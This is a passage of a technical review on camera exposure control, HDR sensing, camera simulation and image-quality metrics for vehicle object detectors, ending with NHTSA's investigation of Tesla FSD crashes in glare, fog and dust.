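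The simulated noise matches that of a cheaper sensor, the Sony IMX249. The recordings already contain some noise, so Onzon and colleagues added only the difference in noise between the two sensors, including the faint horizontal lines that the IMX249 produces.

### Results in simulation and on the road

In the simulated test, the researchers started each pair with an exposure that was too high or too low by a fixed factor and gave each method one frame to correct it. They compared the network with a rule based on average brightness and a published method that maximizes local contrast, fine-tuning a separate detector for each method. The table shows mAP (%) at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

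| Exposure control | Wrong by 1.5 times | Wrong by 4 times | Wrong by 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local contrast | 31.7 | 28.9 | 22.9 |
| Average brightness | 30.9 | 30.0 | 26.8 |
| Network, histograms only | 32.8 | 32.9 | 32.2 |
| Network, detector features only | 33.3 | 33.1 | 31.3 |
| Network, both inputs | 34.0 | 34.1 | 33.4 |

The paper's headline gain of more than 6 points is for tenfold exposure errors. With 1.5-fold errors, which are more typical of steady driving, the network beat the better conventional method by 2.3 points.

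The one-frame limit also disadvantages the average-brightness rule, which multiplies the exposure by half the maximum value divided by the frame's mean. The mean cannot exceed the maximum, so the rule can at most halve the exposure in one step. After a tenfold overexposure, its second frame is still at least five times too bright, whereas the network can divide the exposure by ten immediately. In continuous video, the rule would need about four frames, or an eighth of a second, to correct the error.

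Training the detector on suitable images mattered more than exposure control, much as it did in *Dirty Pixels*. With the average-brightness rule and fourfold errors, a detector trained only on ordinary images scored 18.0%. Fine-tuning on the simulated captures raised this to 29.4%, and including the exposure rule in the fine-tuning raised it to 30.0%. The exposure network then added 4.1 points.

For the road test, Onzon and colleagues mounted two 12-bit cameras side by side behind a windscreen in Munich. One camera used the network and the other used the average-brightness rule, each with its own detector and computer. They drove the same route, with several tunnels, at the same time on two successive days. On the second day, they swapped which camera each method used. On 3,140 frames per method, the network reached an mAP of 32.4%, against 28.8% for the rule. Average precision was higher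 with the network for both cars and vans (58.9% against 54.2%) and people (22.5% against 20.2%).

This gain of 3.6 points is better evidence than the simulated one, because the exposure errors arose in real traffic and both methods could correct them over many frames. The labelling was fairer than in RAWDet-7. When an object was invisible in one camera's frame, annotators copied its box from the other camera's better-exposed frame, so an object lost to bad exposure counted as a miss. But all the driving was in daylight, and the 3,140 frames are far from independent because they came from two drives on one route. The baseline was also a simple rule, and most manufacturers keep their exposure algorithms secret. The re-test of Lens showed how much such a gain can depend on the quality of the baseline's auto-exposure.

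### Combining features instead of pixels

Better control still leaves the camera with one exposure, which has to sacrifice either the dark car or the bright road. In 2024 the same group, now partly at Torc Robotics, a developer of self-driving trucks, extended the method to three. Onzon, Bömer and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Exposure Fusion for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*, left the exposures separate until the detector had extracted features from each:

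1. A network chooses the middle exposure. The other two are 16 times shorter and 16 times longer.
2. The same ISP and the same feature extractor process each of the three captures.
3. At each position, an attention module gives each exposure a weight and adds up the weighted features: f = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃.
4. The rest of the detector works on f as if it came from a single image.

Only the detection loss trains the weights. In one tunnel scene, the shortest exposure received more weight for the area outside and the two longer ones more for the area inside. For the sky, which contains nothing to detect, the weights were about equal. The review *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) describes a family of methods that use attention to determine which exposure to rely on at each position, though these are designed to produce a better picture rather than to improve detection.

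Conventional merging also takes a weighted average, but it averages pixel values and gives saturated pixels zero weight. If nothing moves, this step loses little. Most of the loss occurs when the ISP compresses the merged range. Suppose a logarithmic curve spreads 20 doublings of light, or 120 dB, evenly over the output scale. An object 20% brighter than its background then differs from it by 1.3% of the scale. If the curve has to cover only the 7 doublings of a typical finished picture, the difference is 3.8%. Three separate exposures can each keep this higher contrast in a different part of the scene. Onzon and colleagues add that ISPs tend to produce smooth transitions at the expense of detail, and merged images also have the drop in signal-to-noise ratio where two exposures join.

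On the main test set, feature fusion reached an mAP of 44.2%, which was 2.7 points more than Raw HDR, which merges the exposures before the ISP, and 2.3 points more than Deep HDR, which uses a network to merge them after the ISP. Onzon and colleagues also tested 418 scenes of tunnel entrances and exits, which they selected by hand from three days of driving. The table shows average precision in per cent for three of the six classes, and the mAP for all six.

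| Method | Cars and vans | People | Traffic lights | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure, local contrast | 28.5 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 13.1 |
| Single exposure, learned control | 74.2 | 40.7 | 25.0 | 35.9 |
| Raw HDR | 79.2 | 44.2 | 25.9 | 37.5 |
| Deep HDR | 79.1 | 39.8 | 25.4 | 36.2 |
| Three detectors' results combined | 81.1 | 43.1 | 25.6 | 37.4 |
| Features fused by maximum | 79.6 | 43.6 | 26.5 | 38.6 |
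| Features fused by attention | 80.2 | 45.6 | 27.0 | 39.3 |

Attention scored 1.8 points higher than Raw HDR, and simply taking the largest feature value at each position scored 1.1 points higher. How the features are combined still matters a good deal, because two versions that fused them with a convolution scored below 34%, worse than a single well-chosen exposure. The researchers kept one frame per second, so several of the 418 scenes may show the same tunnel, and a difference of one or two points between the leading methods is not reliable.

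### Results by type of scene

A patent application from the same project, *Methods and Apparatus for Computer Vision Based on Multi-Stream Feature-Domain Fusion* (2024), reports mAP for each of six scene types. It describes an earlier version of the system, with exposures that differ by a factor of 45 and fusion by maximum. It compares this version with two that use a merged HDR image, one with the average-brightness rule and one with learned exposure control.

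| Scenes | Test examples | Merged, average rule | Merged, learned exposure | Fused features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 168 | 23.8 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Cloud or rain | 64 | 14.1 | 27.4 | 19.3 |
| Backlight | 48 | 12.1 | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Tunnel | 60 | 31.2 | 25.2 | 44.0 |
| Dusk | 60 | 26.7 | 31.3 | 33.6 |
| Night | 100 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 34.5 |
| All | 500 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 28.6 |

Across all scenes, learned exposure control and feature fusion each added about 3 points, so exposure control is worth having even with an HDR image. At night and in backlight, fusion did better than merging, though every method did poorly in backlight. Merging with learned exposure scored far higher than any other method in cloud and far lower in tunnels, but this seems more likely to come from a small sample or an error than from the light.

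The published paper doesn't confirm a large advantage in tunnels either. Onzon and colleagues report in the introduction that their method did better than existing image-merging methods in all the scenarios tested, but they note in the supplement that Deep HDR did best on the tunnel part of the main test set. They explain that this part also includes the insides of tunnels, where the light is fairly steady.

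The test in the patent application may also have favoured separate exposures for reasons unrelated to contrast. It averaged results over seven starting exposures, the most extreme of which were off by a factor of about 33,000. Three 12-bit captures, each with 45 times the exposure of the one before, cover about 23 bits of dynamic range, while the merged images had 20. The fused system was therefore more likely to have a usable capture after a very large exposure error, which a camera would seldom make in normal use.

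### The case for an HDR sensor

An HDR sensor removes most of the need to predict exposure. Onzon and colleagues showed this when they recorded their whole dataset, by day and by night, with the IMX490 at a fixed exposure. They then used the recordings to simulate cameras that need exposure control.

Their comparisons of the two approaches give conflicting results. The table shows mAP in per cent, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

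| Test | Single exposure, learned control | Merged HDR image | Fused features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, mixed scenes | 25.0 | 10.6 | – |
| Patent application, mixed scenes | 26.6 | 25.7 | 28.6 |
| Patent application, tunnel entrances and exits | 13.3 | 10.9 | 14.2 |
| 2024, tunnel entrances and exits | 35.9 | 37.5 | 39.3 |

The software made each single exposure from an HDR recording, so anything visible in the exposure was also in the recording. The result in the first row therefore cannot mean that HDR images contain less for a detector to use. The HDR images went through a conventional automotive ISP, while the single exposures went through an ISP trained with the detector. The single exposures also kept the low noise of the HDR sensor, because the researchers did not add the extra noise of the cheaper sensor.

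In the later tests, every method had a trainable ISP, and the gap shrank to a few points. Single exposures beat merged images in one test of tunnel entrances and exits and lost to them in the other, although both tests apparently used the same 418 scenes. A single learned exposure can therefore come close to an HDR image, but these tests don't establish that it is better.

The HDR approach may have room to improve. The shared ISP in the 2024 tests applies the same tone curve everywhere, so it cannot brighten the inside of a tunnel separately from the road outside. Li, Qiu and colleagues trained a local tone-mapping method together with the detector in *Real-Time Scene-Adaptive Tone Mapping for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection* (2025). They report better detection in difficult driving scenes than with traditional tone mapping or other learned ISPs, and real-time processing of 4K images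 on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer for robots and vehicles. An engineer can also use their method to adapt a detector trained on ordinary images to raw HDR input with little extra effort. Local tone mapping addresses the loss of contrast that motivated feature fusion, without tripling the feature extractor's computation.

HDR sensors do not fully solve the exposure problem. Onzon and colleagues put the range of these sensors at 120 to 140 dB and that of the most extreme scenes, such as driving out of a tunnel into the sun, at up to 180 dB. In practice, lens glare may limit the range a camera can capture before the sensor does.

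### What several exposures cost

Motion is a problem for HDR sensors that take exposures one after another. With a 60-degree lens and an image 960 pixels wide, a car crossing 20 metres ahead at 50 km/h moves about 9 pixels in 15 milliseconds. When Onzon and colleagues tried an existing method of choosing and merging exposures on their own camera, vehicles and lane markings showed severe ghosting. Split-pixel sensors reduce the delay between exposures but leave less light-sensitive area for each photodiode, which reduces resolution and raises the price. Sensors that interleave their exposures cannot use a global shutter, which exposes all rows at the same moment.

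Feature fusion also needs several exposures, so motion can affect it too. It may tolerate small shifts better than pixel merging does, because neighboring positions in a late feature map of a standard ResNet are 16 pixels apart in the image. Fusing after the last of four stages gave an mAP of 44.2%, compared with 43.3% after the first. This fits the explanation but does not test it, because the software simulated all three captures from one HDR frame, so they were perfectly aligned. On a real camera that takes the exposures one after another, fusion could lose part of its lead of 2 to 3 points.

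A second camera can take some of the exposures instead. *Capturing Stable HDR Videos Using a Dual-Camera System* (2025) describes a system that combines images from two unsynchronised cameras into HDR video, using one stream to keep the brightness steady and the other to supply detail. It reports that networks that do both at once come to depend strongly on the exposure pattern in their training data. A detector trained on exposures that differ by a factor of exactly 16 might likewise perform worse if a carmaker later changed that factor.

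Neural auto-exposure avoids these hardware costs because it runs on an inexpensive sensor and adds only a small network. There is still commercial interest in the method. Torc's Canadian subsidiary filed another US patent application for it in December 2025 (Onzon, Heide and Mannan, 2026, *Method and System for Determining Auto-Exposure for High-Dynamic Range Object Detection*).

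## Predicting a detector's performance from the camera's specification

Carmakers choose a camera years before the car goes on sale. Nobody has driving images from the finished system yet, so engineers can't train a detector on them or measure its mAP. Instead, they can simulate the camera and run a detector on the simulated images. They can also measure a prototype's noise, sharpness and contrast in the laboratory and infer how well a detector would work.

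### Simulating the scene and the camera

The best-documented simulator for this purpose comes from Stanford University. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2019), in *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection*, describe its steps:

1. The software assembles a three-dimensional street from models of buildings, cars and people, with surface properties measured on real materials.
2. Ray tracing calculates the scene's radiance, which is the light that each point sends towards the camera at each wavelength.
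3. A lens model follows this light through every glass surface to the sensor.
4. A sensor model converts the light into voltages, adds noise and produces digital values.
5. An image-processing stage turns these values into a picture, or leaves them raw.
6. A detector trains on some of the images and processes the rest as a test. The labels are exact because the software placed every object itself.

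Starting from radiance matters because a photograph contains only what one camera recorded. From the radiance, engineers can calculate what a camera with a different lens, pixel or exposure would have recorded of the same street.

The 2019 tests kept the sensor's area fixed and varied the pixel size, with a new detector trained for each size. Average precision for cars fell to 50% at about 110 metres with pixels 1.5 micrometres wide, and at 55 metres with pixels 6 micrometres wide. The tests also varied the exposure time, using a slightly easier set of cars. In bright scenes, the distance at which average precision fell to 50% was about 140 metres with the best of three exposures, 0.12 milliseconds. It was 125 metres with an exposure 100 times longer, and 100 metres with one 10 times shorter. In scenes with a fiftieth of the light, it was 130 metres with the longest exposure and 35 metres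 or less with the other two.

Two exposure methods with similar average scores can differ in a dangerous case. Setting the exposure from the centre of the frame scored about as well overall as merging three exposures. But in one scene, a shiny white car in the centre caused a very short exposure, and the detector missed a red car in the shadow of a building, though it found that car in the merged image.

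### When the camera changes after training

In *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), Liu, Lian and colleagues used the simulator to train a detector for one camera and test it on another. They trained Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, from random initial weights each time. The table shows average precision (%) for cars on raw colour images.

| Test images | Trained on 8 bits | Trained on 10 bits | Trained on 16 bits |
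|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 37.5 | 21.3 | 9.1 |
| 10 bits | 9.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 |
| 16 bits | 3.4 | 71.8 | 79.2 |

Increasing the bit depth from 10 to 16 made almost no difference when the training and test images had the same bit depth, but a mismatch lowered performance by 7 to 10 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network relies on the number of intensity levels. An engineer might avoid some of this loss by converting the new camera's values to the bit depth of the training images.

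The low score with 8 bits is harder to explain. Interpolating the missing colours raised it from 37.5% to 80.0%, although interpolation uses the same 8-bit readings and can't add information about the scene. Eight bits were also enough for a monochrome sensor, whose raw images gave 78.6%. The detector apparently learned poorly from coarse values in a colour mosaic, much as the networks of Hansen and colleagues learned poorly from unevenly distributed values.

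Exposure had a different effect. Setting it by the brightest part of the scene often left cars too dark, and a detector trained and tested on such images scored 71.2%. The same detector scored 77.3% on images exposed for the centre of the frame, close to the 79.3% of a detector trained on images exposed that way. Poor exposure had therefore done little harm to what the detector learned, but it had removed information from the test images that retraining couldn't restore.

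These results are now mainly of historical interest. The simulated sensor had a range of only 55 dB, most of the scenes were daytime streets, and the detector was trained on 3,000 images. A detector trained on many cameras would probably depend less on bit depth.

### Simulated night scenes and two HDR sensors

*ISETHDR*, which first appeared in 2024 and in a journal in 2025, extended the simulator to night driving. It contains 2,000 scenes of country roads with vehicles, people, cyclists and deer. The software renders each scene four times, once with light from the sky alone, once with headlights, once with streetlights and once with other lamps. Light from independent sources simply adds up, so the total at each point and wavelength is

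L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄

where L₁ to L₄ are the four renderings and w₁ to w₄ set the strength of each kind of light. Reducing the weight of the sky by several powers of ten turns day into night while the headlights stay as bright as before. This takes far less time than tracing the rays again.

The lens model includes light scattered by dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture. It calculates how the lens spreads light from a single point and applies that pattern to the whole scene. Other researchers paste a picture of flare onto a finished photograph, but they have to guess how bright the light source was because it has usually saturated the sensor. The model leaves out reflections between lens surfaces, which can also matter in scenes with a high dynamic range.

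*ISETHDR*, which Ford partly funded, compares two sensor designs that need only one shot. The first is a split-pixel sensor whose small photodiode is 100 times less sensitive than the large one. Over the whole dataset, adding the small photodiode to the large one left average precision for cars at 39% and raised it for people from 22.4% to 24.4%, which the paper does not count as a significant gain. The design made objects easier to see in a tunnel scene and beside a headlight, and the paper argues that an average over many scenes masks such cases. That is plausible, but the paper shows only individual images. A test set of tunnels and oncoming headlights would measure the benefit.

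The second design replaces one of the two green filters in each group of four pixels with a clear one. A colour filter blocks roughly two thirds of the light, so a clear pixel collects about three times as many photons. Where shot noise dominates, this improves its signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about 1.7, but the pixel also saturates three times as fast. The researchers trained two networks to reconstruct colour pictures, one for the ordinary sensor and one for the sensor with clear pixels. They then ran YOLOX, already trained on ordinary photographs, on both sets of pictures. Average precision for cars was 32% with the ordinary sensor and 35% with the clear pixels.

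The three-point gain is modest compared with how visibly noise drops in the dark parts of the pictures. It may also be slightly too high for both sensors, because the reconstruction networks' training images included scenes from the same dataset. A detector trained directly on the new sensor's output might gain more or less.

### How well simulation matches real cameras

The Stanford group has checked parts of the chain separately. It compared the sensor model with a real camera viewing a measured scene, and the lens model with physical laws and commercial optical software. Liu and colleagues consider it impractical to check the full system, because that would require labelled images from a real camera and a simulated copy of every scene in them.

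For night driving, the comparison is only visual. The researchers photographed a street with a Google Pixel 4a at several exposure times and simulated the same phone in a similar scene. In both series, a cyclist became more visible as exposure time increased, until flare from the headlights behind the cyclist covered part of the figure. The flare covered similar areas in the real and simulated images, but the researchers could not measure the brightness of every point in the real street.

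An indirect test is whether a detector trained on simulated images works on real ones. *Neural Network Generalization* compared three collections of real driving images with simulated ones from the Stanford software, called ISETAuto. Among the real collections, BDD comes from many cameras, and Cityscapes covers streets in 50 cities. The table shows average precision for cars, in per cent.

| Training images | Tested on KITTI | Tested on BDD | Tested on Cityscapes |
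|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 89.5 | 25.4 | 35.3 |
| BDD | 67.5 | 69.5 | 66.1 |
| Cityscapes | 64.7 | 42.3 | 69.6 |
| ISETAuto (simulated) | 61.7 | 47.3 | 58.6 |

Performance dropped about as much when detectors moved from simulated to real images as when they moved between two real collections. The collections also differ in their scenes and in the smallest cars they label, so the table doesn't isolate the camera's effect. More importantly, this test can't show whether the camera that performs best in simulation would also perform best on the road, which is what a carmaker needs to know.

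Yan, Bryson and Dansereau (2025), in *JOCA*, show that the ranking of two cameras can easily change. They simulated driving with two commercial cameras and an adapted version of the exposure network by Onzon and colleagues. They also let an optimiser choose the camera's position, lens and sensor while the exposure network and detector were training. They took the noise level from measurements of one physical camera and then increased it. The table shows mAP in per cent.

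| Noise level | FLIR, 1.55-micrometre pixels | Basler, 3.75-micrometre pixels | Optimised camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 31.8 | 28.9 | 32.5 |
| 10 times higher | 26.3 | 28.6 | 29.6 |
| 20 times higher | 23.4 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

The detector did better with the small-pixel FLIR camera at the measured noise level, but better with the large-pixel camera at ten times that noise. A simulator that badly underestimates noise at night could therefore lead to the wrong choice of camera. The noise level at which the ranking reverses also depends on the score: the detector still found a larger share of the objects with the FLIR camera at ten times the noise, and that lead disappeared only at twenty times.

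In the clearest numerical check, *Image Sensor Noise model for Image System Simulation* (Koren, 2026), Koren measured the noise of an ordinary 24-megapixel camera and used it to predict the camera's performance with a thirty-second of the light. Koren scored performance by information capacity, the number of bits that a pixel can convey about an edge with a contrast of 4 to 1. The simulated and real values differed by about 12%. Koren founded Imatest, which sells the simulator. The paper lists the simulation of HDR sensors as future work, so the strongest evidence for simulated noise doesn't yet cover the sensors that carmakers use most.

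### The automotive image-quality standard

Laboratory tests of cameras don't require simulated streets, but manufacturers have long measured their cameras in different ways. In 2016, IEEE set up the P2020 working group to agree on common methods. The board approved the group's standard, IEEE 2020-2024, in December 2024, and IEEE published it in March 2025. The standard is now in force, and a further project under the same name is meant to cover how installation in a vehicle and dynamic behaviour affect image quality.

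The standard's seven groups of indicators cover flare, noise, dynamic range, sharpness, flicker, contrast and geometric calibration checks. For dynamic range, it uses a contrast-to-noise ratio instead of the usual signal-to-noise ratio. Image Engineering, a company that makes camera tests, explains that the contrast-to-noise ratio accounts for flare. Scattered light raises the signal in a dark area, which can make the signal-to-noise ratio look better while the object there becomes harder to see.

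Measuring noise required new methods because older tests were designed for sensors with one smooth response. The linear part of the EMVA standard covers only cameras whose output is proportional to the light. Engineers plot noise against signal, producing a graph called the photon transfer curve, and fit it with three parameters, for dark noise, shot noise and PRNU.

An HDR sensor that joins several readings does not follow this curve. In the earlier example of two exposures with a ratio of 16, the noise jumps from about 100 to 400 units at the join, although the signal hardly changes. The three numbers cannot reproduce this step, and a test at a few brightness levels could miss it. *Evaluation of Signal and Noise Metrics of High Dynamic Range Image Sensors* (Skorka, Romanczyk and colleagues, 2024) points out that automotive sensors run mostly in HDR mode, while the older procedures suit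 the standard mode. The newer methods record raw video of charts with a wide range of brightness. *A review of IEEE P2020 noise metrics* (Skorka and Romanczyk) uses such recordings to extract random noise, fixed-pattern noise and the signal-to-noise ratio as a curve.

### Contrast detection probability

Even a correct noise curve doesn't directly answer whether a pedestrian will stand out from the road. Geese, Seger and Paolillo, in *Detection Probabilities* (2018), argued that most accepted indicators predict the performance of a safety system poorly. They proposed contrast detection probability (CDP), the probability that the camera reproduces a known contrast within a chosen tolerance:

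CDP = probability that C × (1 − δ) ≤ measured contrast ≤ C × (1 + δ)

Here C is the true contrast and δ is the tolerance. In a test, software takes pairs of pixels from two grey patches and counts how often their contrast falls within the limits. According to Image Engineering, the P2020 group later renamed the metric contrast transfer accuracy, which is a better description because the test doesn't involve a detector.

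A related metric, the contrast signal-to-noise ratio (CSNR), is the mean measured contrast divided by its standard deviation. Suppose an object is 20% brighter than its background, and the sensor has a read noise of 2 electrons. If the background gives 1,000 electrons and the object 1,200, the measured contrast has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of about 0.051. With a tolerance of 50%, the limits are 0.10 and 0.30, nearly two standard deviations either side of the mean, so CDP is about 95%. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, assuming normally distributed noise.

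| Background and object (electrons) | CDP, 10% tolerance | CDP, 50% tolerance | CSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 120 | 10% | 45% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 and 1,200 | 30% | 95% | 3.9 |
| 5,000 and 6,000 | 62% | 100% | 8.7 |
| 1,000 and 1,200, plus 1,000 of scattered light on each | 1% | 50% | 2.9 |

The same camera and object can have a CDP of 30% or 95% depending on the tolerance, so a CDP figure means little unless the tolerance is stated. In the last row, scattered light halves the contrast to 0.10. This is a serious error under CDP, even though the object remains fairly distinct from the background and CSNR falls by only a quarter. CSNR might better predict the performance of a detector that needs a visible edge rather than an accurate contrast.

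Neither metric accounts for object size. Both compare single pixels, while a detector can combine hundreds of pixels from a nearby pedestrian but only a few from a distant one.

### Whether laboratory metrics track detection

Klein, Eleftheriou and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of image quality metrics designed for DRI tasks with automotive cameras*, compared CDP and CSNR with the accuracy of a neural network that reads number plates. They simulated an 8-bit camera and about 7,000 plates with different brightness and contrast, and counted a plate as read only if every character was right. The correlation between CDP and the share of plates read was above 0.8 for medium and large characters, but lower for small characters in noisy images. CSNR did about as well once they capped it at a threshold, but they had no principled way to choose that threshold.

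This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the comparison covered conditions from nearly invisible to perfectly clear, and almost any sensible measure of contrast would correlate with reading over such a range. Choosing between two good cameras requires finer distinctions. Klein and colleagues, who work for the camera-testing company DXOMARK, planned to repeat the comparison with several real cameras.

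Noise and sharpness on their own predict detection less reliably. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* had already found that pictures with gamma values too extreme for any photographer to accept were as useful to a detector as normal ones. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) directly tested how noise and sharpness relate to detection. It added blur and noise to satellite images of ships and trained three small detectors separately for each combination.

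With pixels covering 1 metre on the ground, a roughly fourfold cut in the signal-to-noise ratio lowered the average precision of YOLOv5s from 38.3% to 35.5%. NanoDet scored 27.1% both before and after the cut, and 29.6% at a ratio in between. Blur lowered the YOLOv5s score more than noise did, but more blur did not always mean a lower score. YOLOv5s scored 33.2% when 1.5% of the contrast remained in the finest detail the pixels could sample, and 34.8% when only 1% remained. Severe blur and noise together caused the largest losses.

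Each result came from a single training run, so some of these reversals are probably due to chance. Overall, though, detection changed little over a wide range of moderate quality and then fell sharply. A camera's noise figure may therefore be of little use for predicting mAP in good conditions but very useful near the point where detection drops. Tests with road images are needed to find that point for road users.

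The choice of metric matters for windscreens too. *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) compared optical measurements with the accuracy of networks that label every pixel of a scene. A common sharpness measure, the contrast that remains at a fixed level of fine detail, wasn't enough to predict the networks' accuracy. The Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of an imaged point with that from a perfect lens, predicted it better.

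None of these studies compares the contrast metric with the mAP of a road-user detector across several real cameras. Until someone does, a good score on the metric shows that a camera preserves contrast, which a detector needs, but not how many pedestrians the detector will find.

### Disturbances that occur together

Most laboratory tests isolate one disturbance, but a camera on the road faces several at once. *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection* classifies 30 disturbances, using a scheme adapted from one first developed for laser scanners. It also tests obstruction and windscreen distortion separately and then together, and finds that the combined loss is not the sum of the separate losses.

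Two disturbances together can cause a smaller or larger loss than the sum of their separate losses. If dirt and distortion each cause a detector to miss 20% of cars, independently of each other, together they cause it to miss 36%, not 40%. If both affect the same small, distant cars, the loss may stay near 20%. But a car that is recognisable despite either disturbance may become unrecognisable with both, so the total can exceed 40%. Passing a separate test for each factor therefore doesn't guarantee that a camera will perform adequately behind a dirty, curved windscreen at night.

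### LED flicker against motion blur

Some requirements conflict. Avoiding flicker from LED lamps requires a long exposure, which increases motion blur. Gabriel Bowers of the driver-assistance company Mobileye told AutoSens, which organises conferences on vehicle sensing, that the lowest rate to expect is about 90 flashes per second. At that rate, an 11-millisecond exposure covers a full cycle. If the lamp is lit for a tenth of each cycle, a 1-millisecond exposure would miss the flash completely about four times out of five.

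The longer exposure blurs everything that moves across the image. At 120 km/h, a car travels 37 centimetres in 11 milliseconds. Bowers calculates that a road sign blurs across about 3 micrometres of the sensor from 50 metres away and 7 micrometres from 30 metres. With pixels 2.1 micrometres wide, the blur spans 1.4 and 3.3 pixels. The sign's image grows by only two thirds over the same distance, so the sign can become harder to read as the car approaches.

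More dynamic range doesn't remove the conflict between reducing flicker and reducing blur. Perks, Hung and colleagues, from the sensor maker onsemi, describe a sensor with overflow capacitors that records 110 dB in one flicker-free exposure. The capacitors don't shorten that exposure. A second exposure extends the range to as much as 150 dB. Older sensors that merged three or four exposures took some short, sharp ones, and Bowers says the newer designs reduce flicker but increase blur.

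Motion blur can considerably reduce a detector's accuracy. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, four times the normal motion blur lowered the FLIR camera's mAP from 31.8% to 27.1%. A photograph of a stationary chart would not show this loss, and a long exposure might even look better because it contains less noise. Bowers recommends measuring the signal-to-noise ratio separately for coarse and fine detail, since blur destroys fine detail first. Bowers would also choose the exposure for the task, because reading motorway signs and detecting traffic lights in a city require different compromises.

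## The US investigation of Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Crash reports can reveal camera failures that simulations and laboratory chart tests missed before a car went on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, is using such reports to investigate Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to supervise it. It uses only cameras to observe the road.

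NHTSA is investigating whether FSD detects when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. In its published summaries and requests, the agency doesn't attribute any crash to sensor noise or limited dynamic range. It also doesn't state which condition was present in which crash, so it is unclear how many involved glare.

### From four crashes to an engineering analysis

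NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD on. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, this is historically the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. When the analysis opened, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and the investigation covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. None of the nine crashes came from an owner's complaint, judging by the empty list in NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report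 Identification Numbers* (2026).

The agency reported in its closing summary, also called *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that in the crashes it had reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording ties this last finding to the additional crashes. Some news reports apply it to all nine, but the fatal crash involved a pedestrian.

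The investigation concerns Tesla's degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. Tesla introduced it in mid-2021, when it began phasing out radar. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the system the next day.

Tesla's own analysis, which is not public, was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update would apparently not have changed the other six. Even for the three, the phrase could mean only an earlier alert, which might not have prevented the crash. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that opened the engineering analysis, raises concerns about both the original and updated systems, although NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released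 the update or which cars had it. The agency also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD on, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count is also not enough to determine whether FSD is more dangerous than a human driver in poor visibility, which would require the distance driven in such conditions with and without FSD. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by weather.

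### Detecting an object and detecting an impaired camera

If fog hides a stopped truck, an object detector may report nothing, just as it would on an empty road. Its confidence values don't help, because it gives them only for objects it has proposed. The car therefore needs a separate estimate of how well its cameras can see.

Object detection and degradation detection can fail separately. An object detector may miss a cyclist in clear weather, and a degradation detector may miss thick fog on an empty road. The dangerous case is when both fail at once, because the car then gives the driver no sign that anything is wrong.

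NHTSA has shifted its attention towards whether Tesla's FSD warns drivers when its perception is degraded. In November 2024, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) defined the alleged defect as FSD's failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond to it appropriately. Since March 2026, the agency has defined it as the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. A better object detector would therefore not fully resolve the agency's concern, though it might reduce the number of warnings needed.

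NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can correct, such as rain, which wipers can clear, and darkness, which headlights can light. NHTSA adds that exposure compensation may correct for light shining into the camera, so glare matters to the investigation when adjusting the exposure isn't enough.

A correct warning can still come too late. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop. At that speed the car covers 97 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the alert must come at least 3.5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. NHTSA has not published the actual warning times.

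A system that warns earlier must act on weaker evidence, so it produces more false alarms. Suppose the cameras are badly impaired in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the system catches 95% of those minutes but also raises an alarm in 1% of clear ones. In a million minutes, it would give 950 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. About 91% of the alerts would be false, and drivers might learn to ignore them. If the system also brakes when it detects poor visibility, false alarms can also be dangerous.

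### What Tesla means by "direct photon count"

Tesla gave its best-known answer to the glare problem on an earnings call in April 2025, when Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked how a vision-only system would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Elon Musk replied that glare does not blind the camera, because Tesla uses "direct photon count". Musk said that the usual image signal processor (ISP) washes out the image and adds noise when the camera points at the sun, and that Tesla had made a breakthrough "some time ago" by bypassing the processor.

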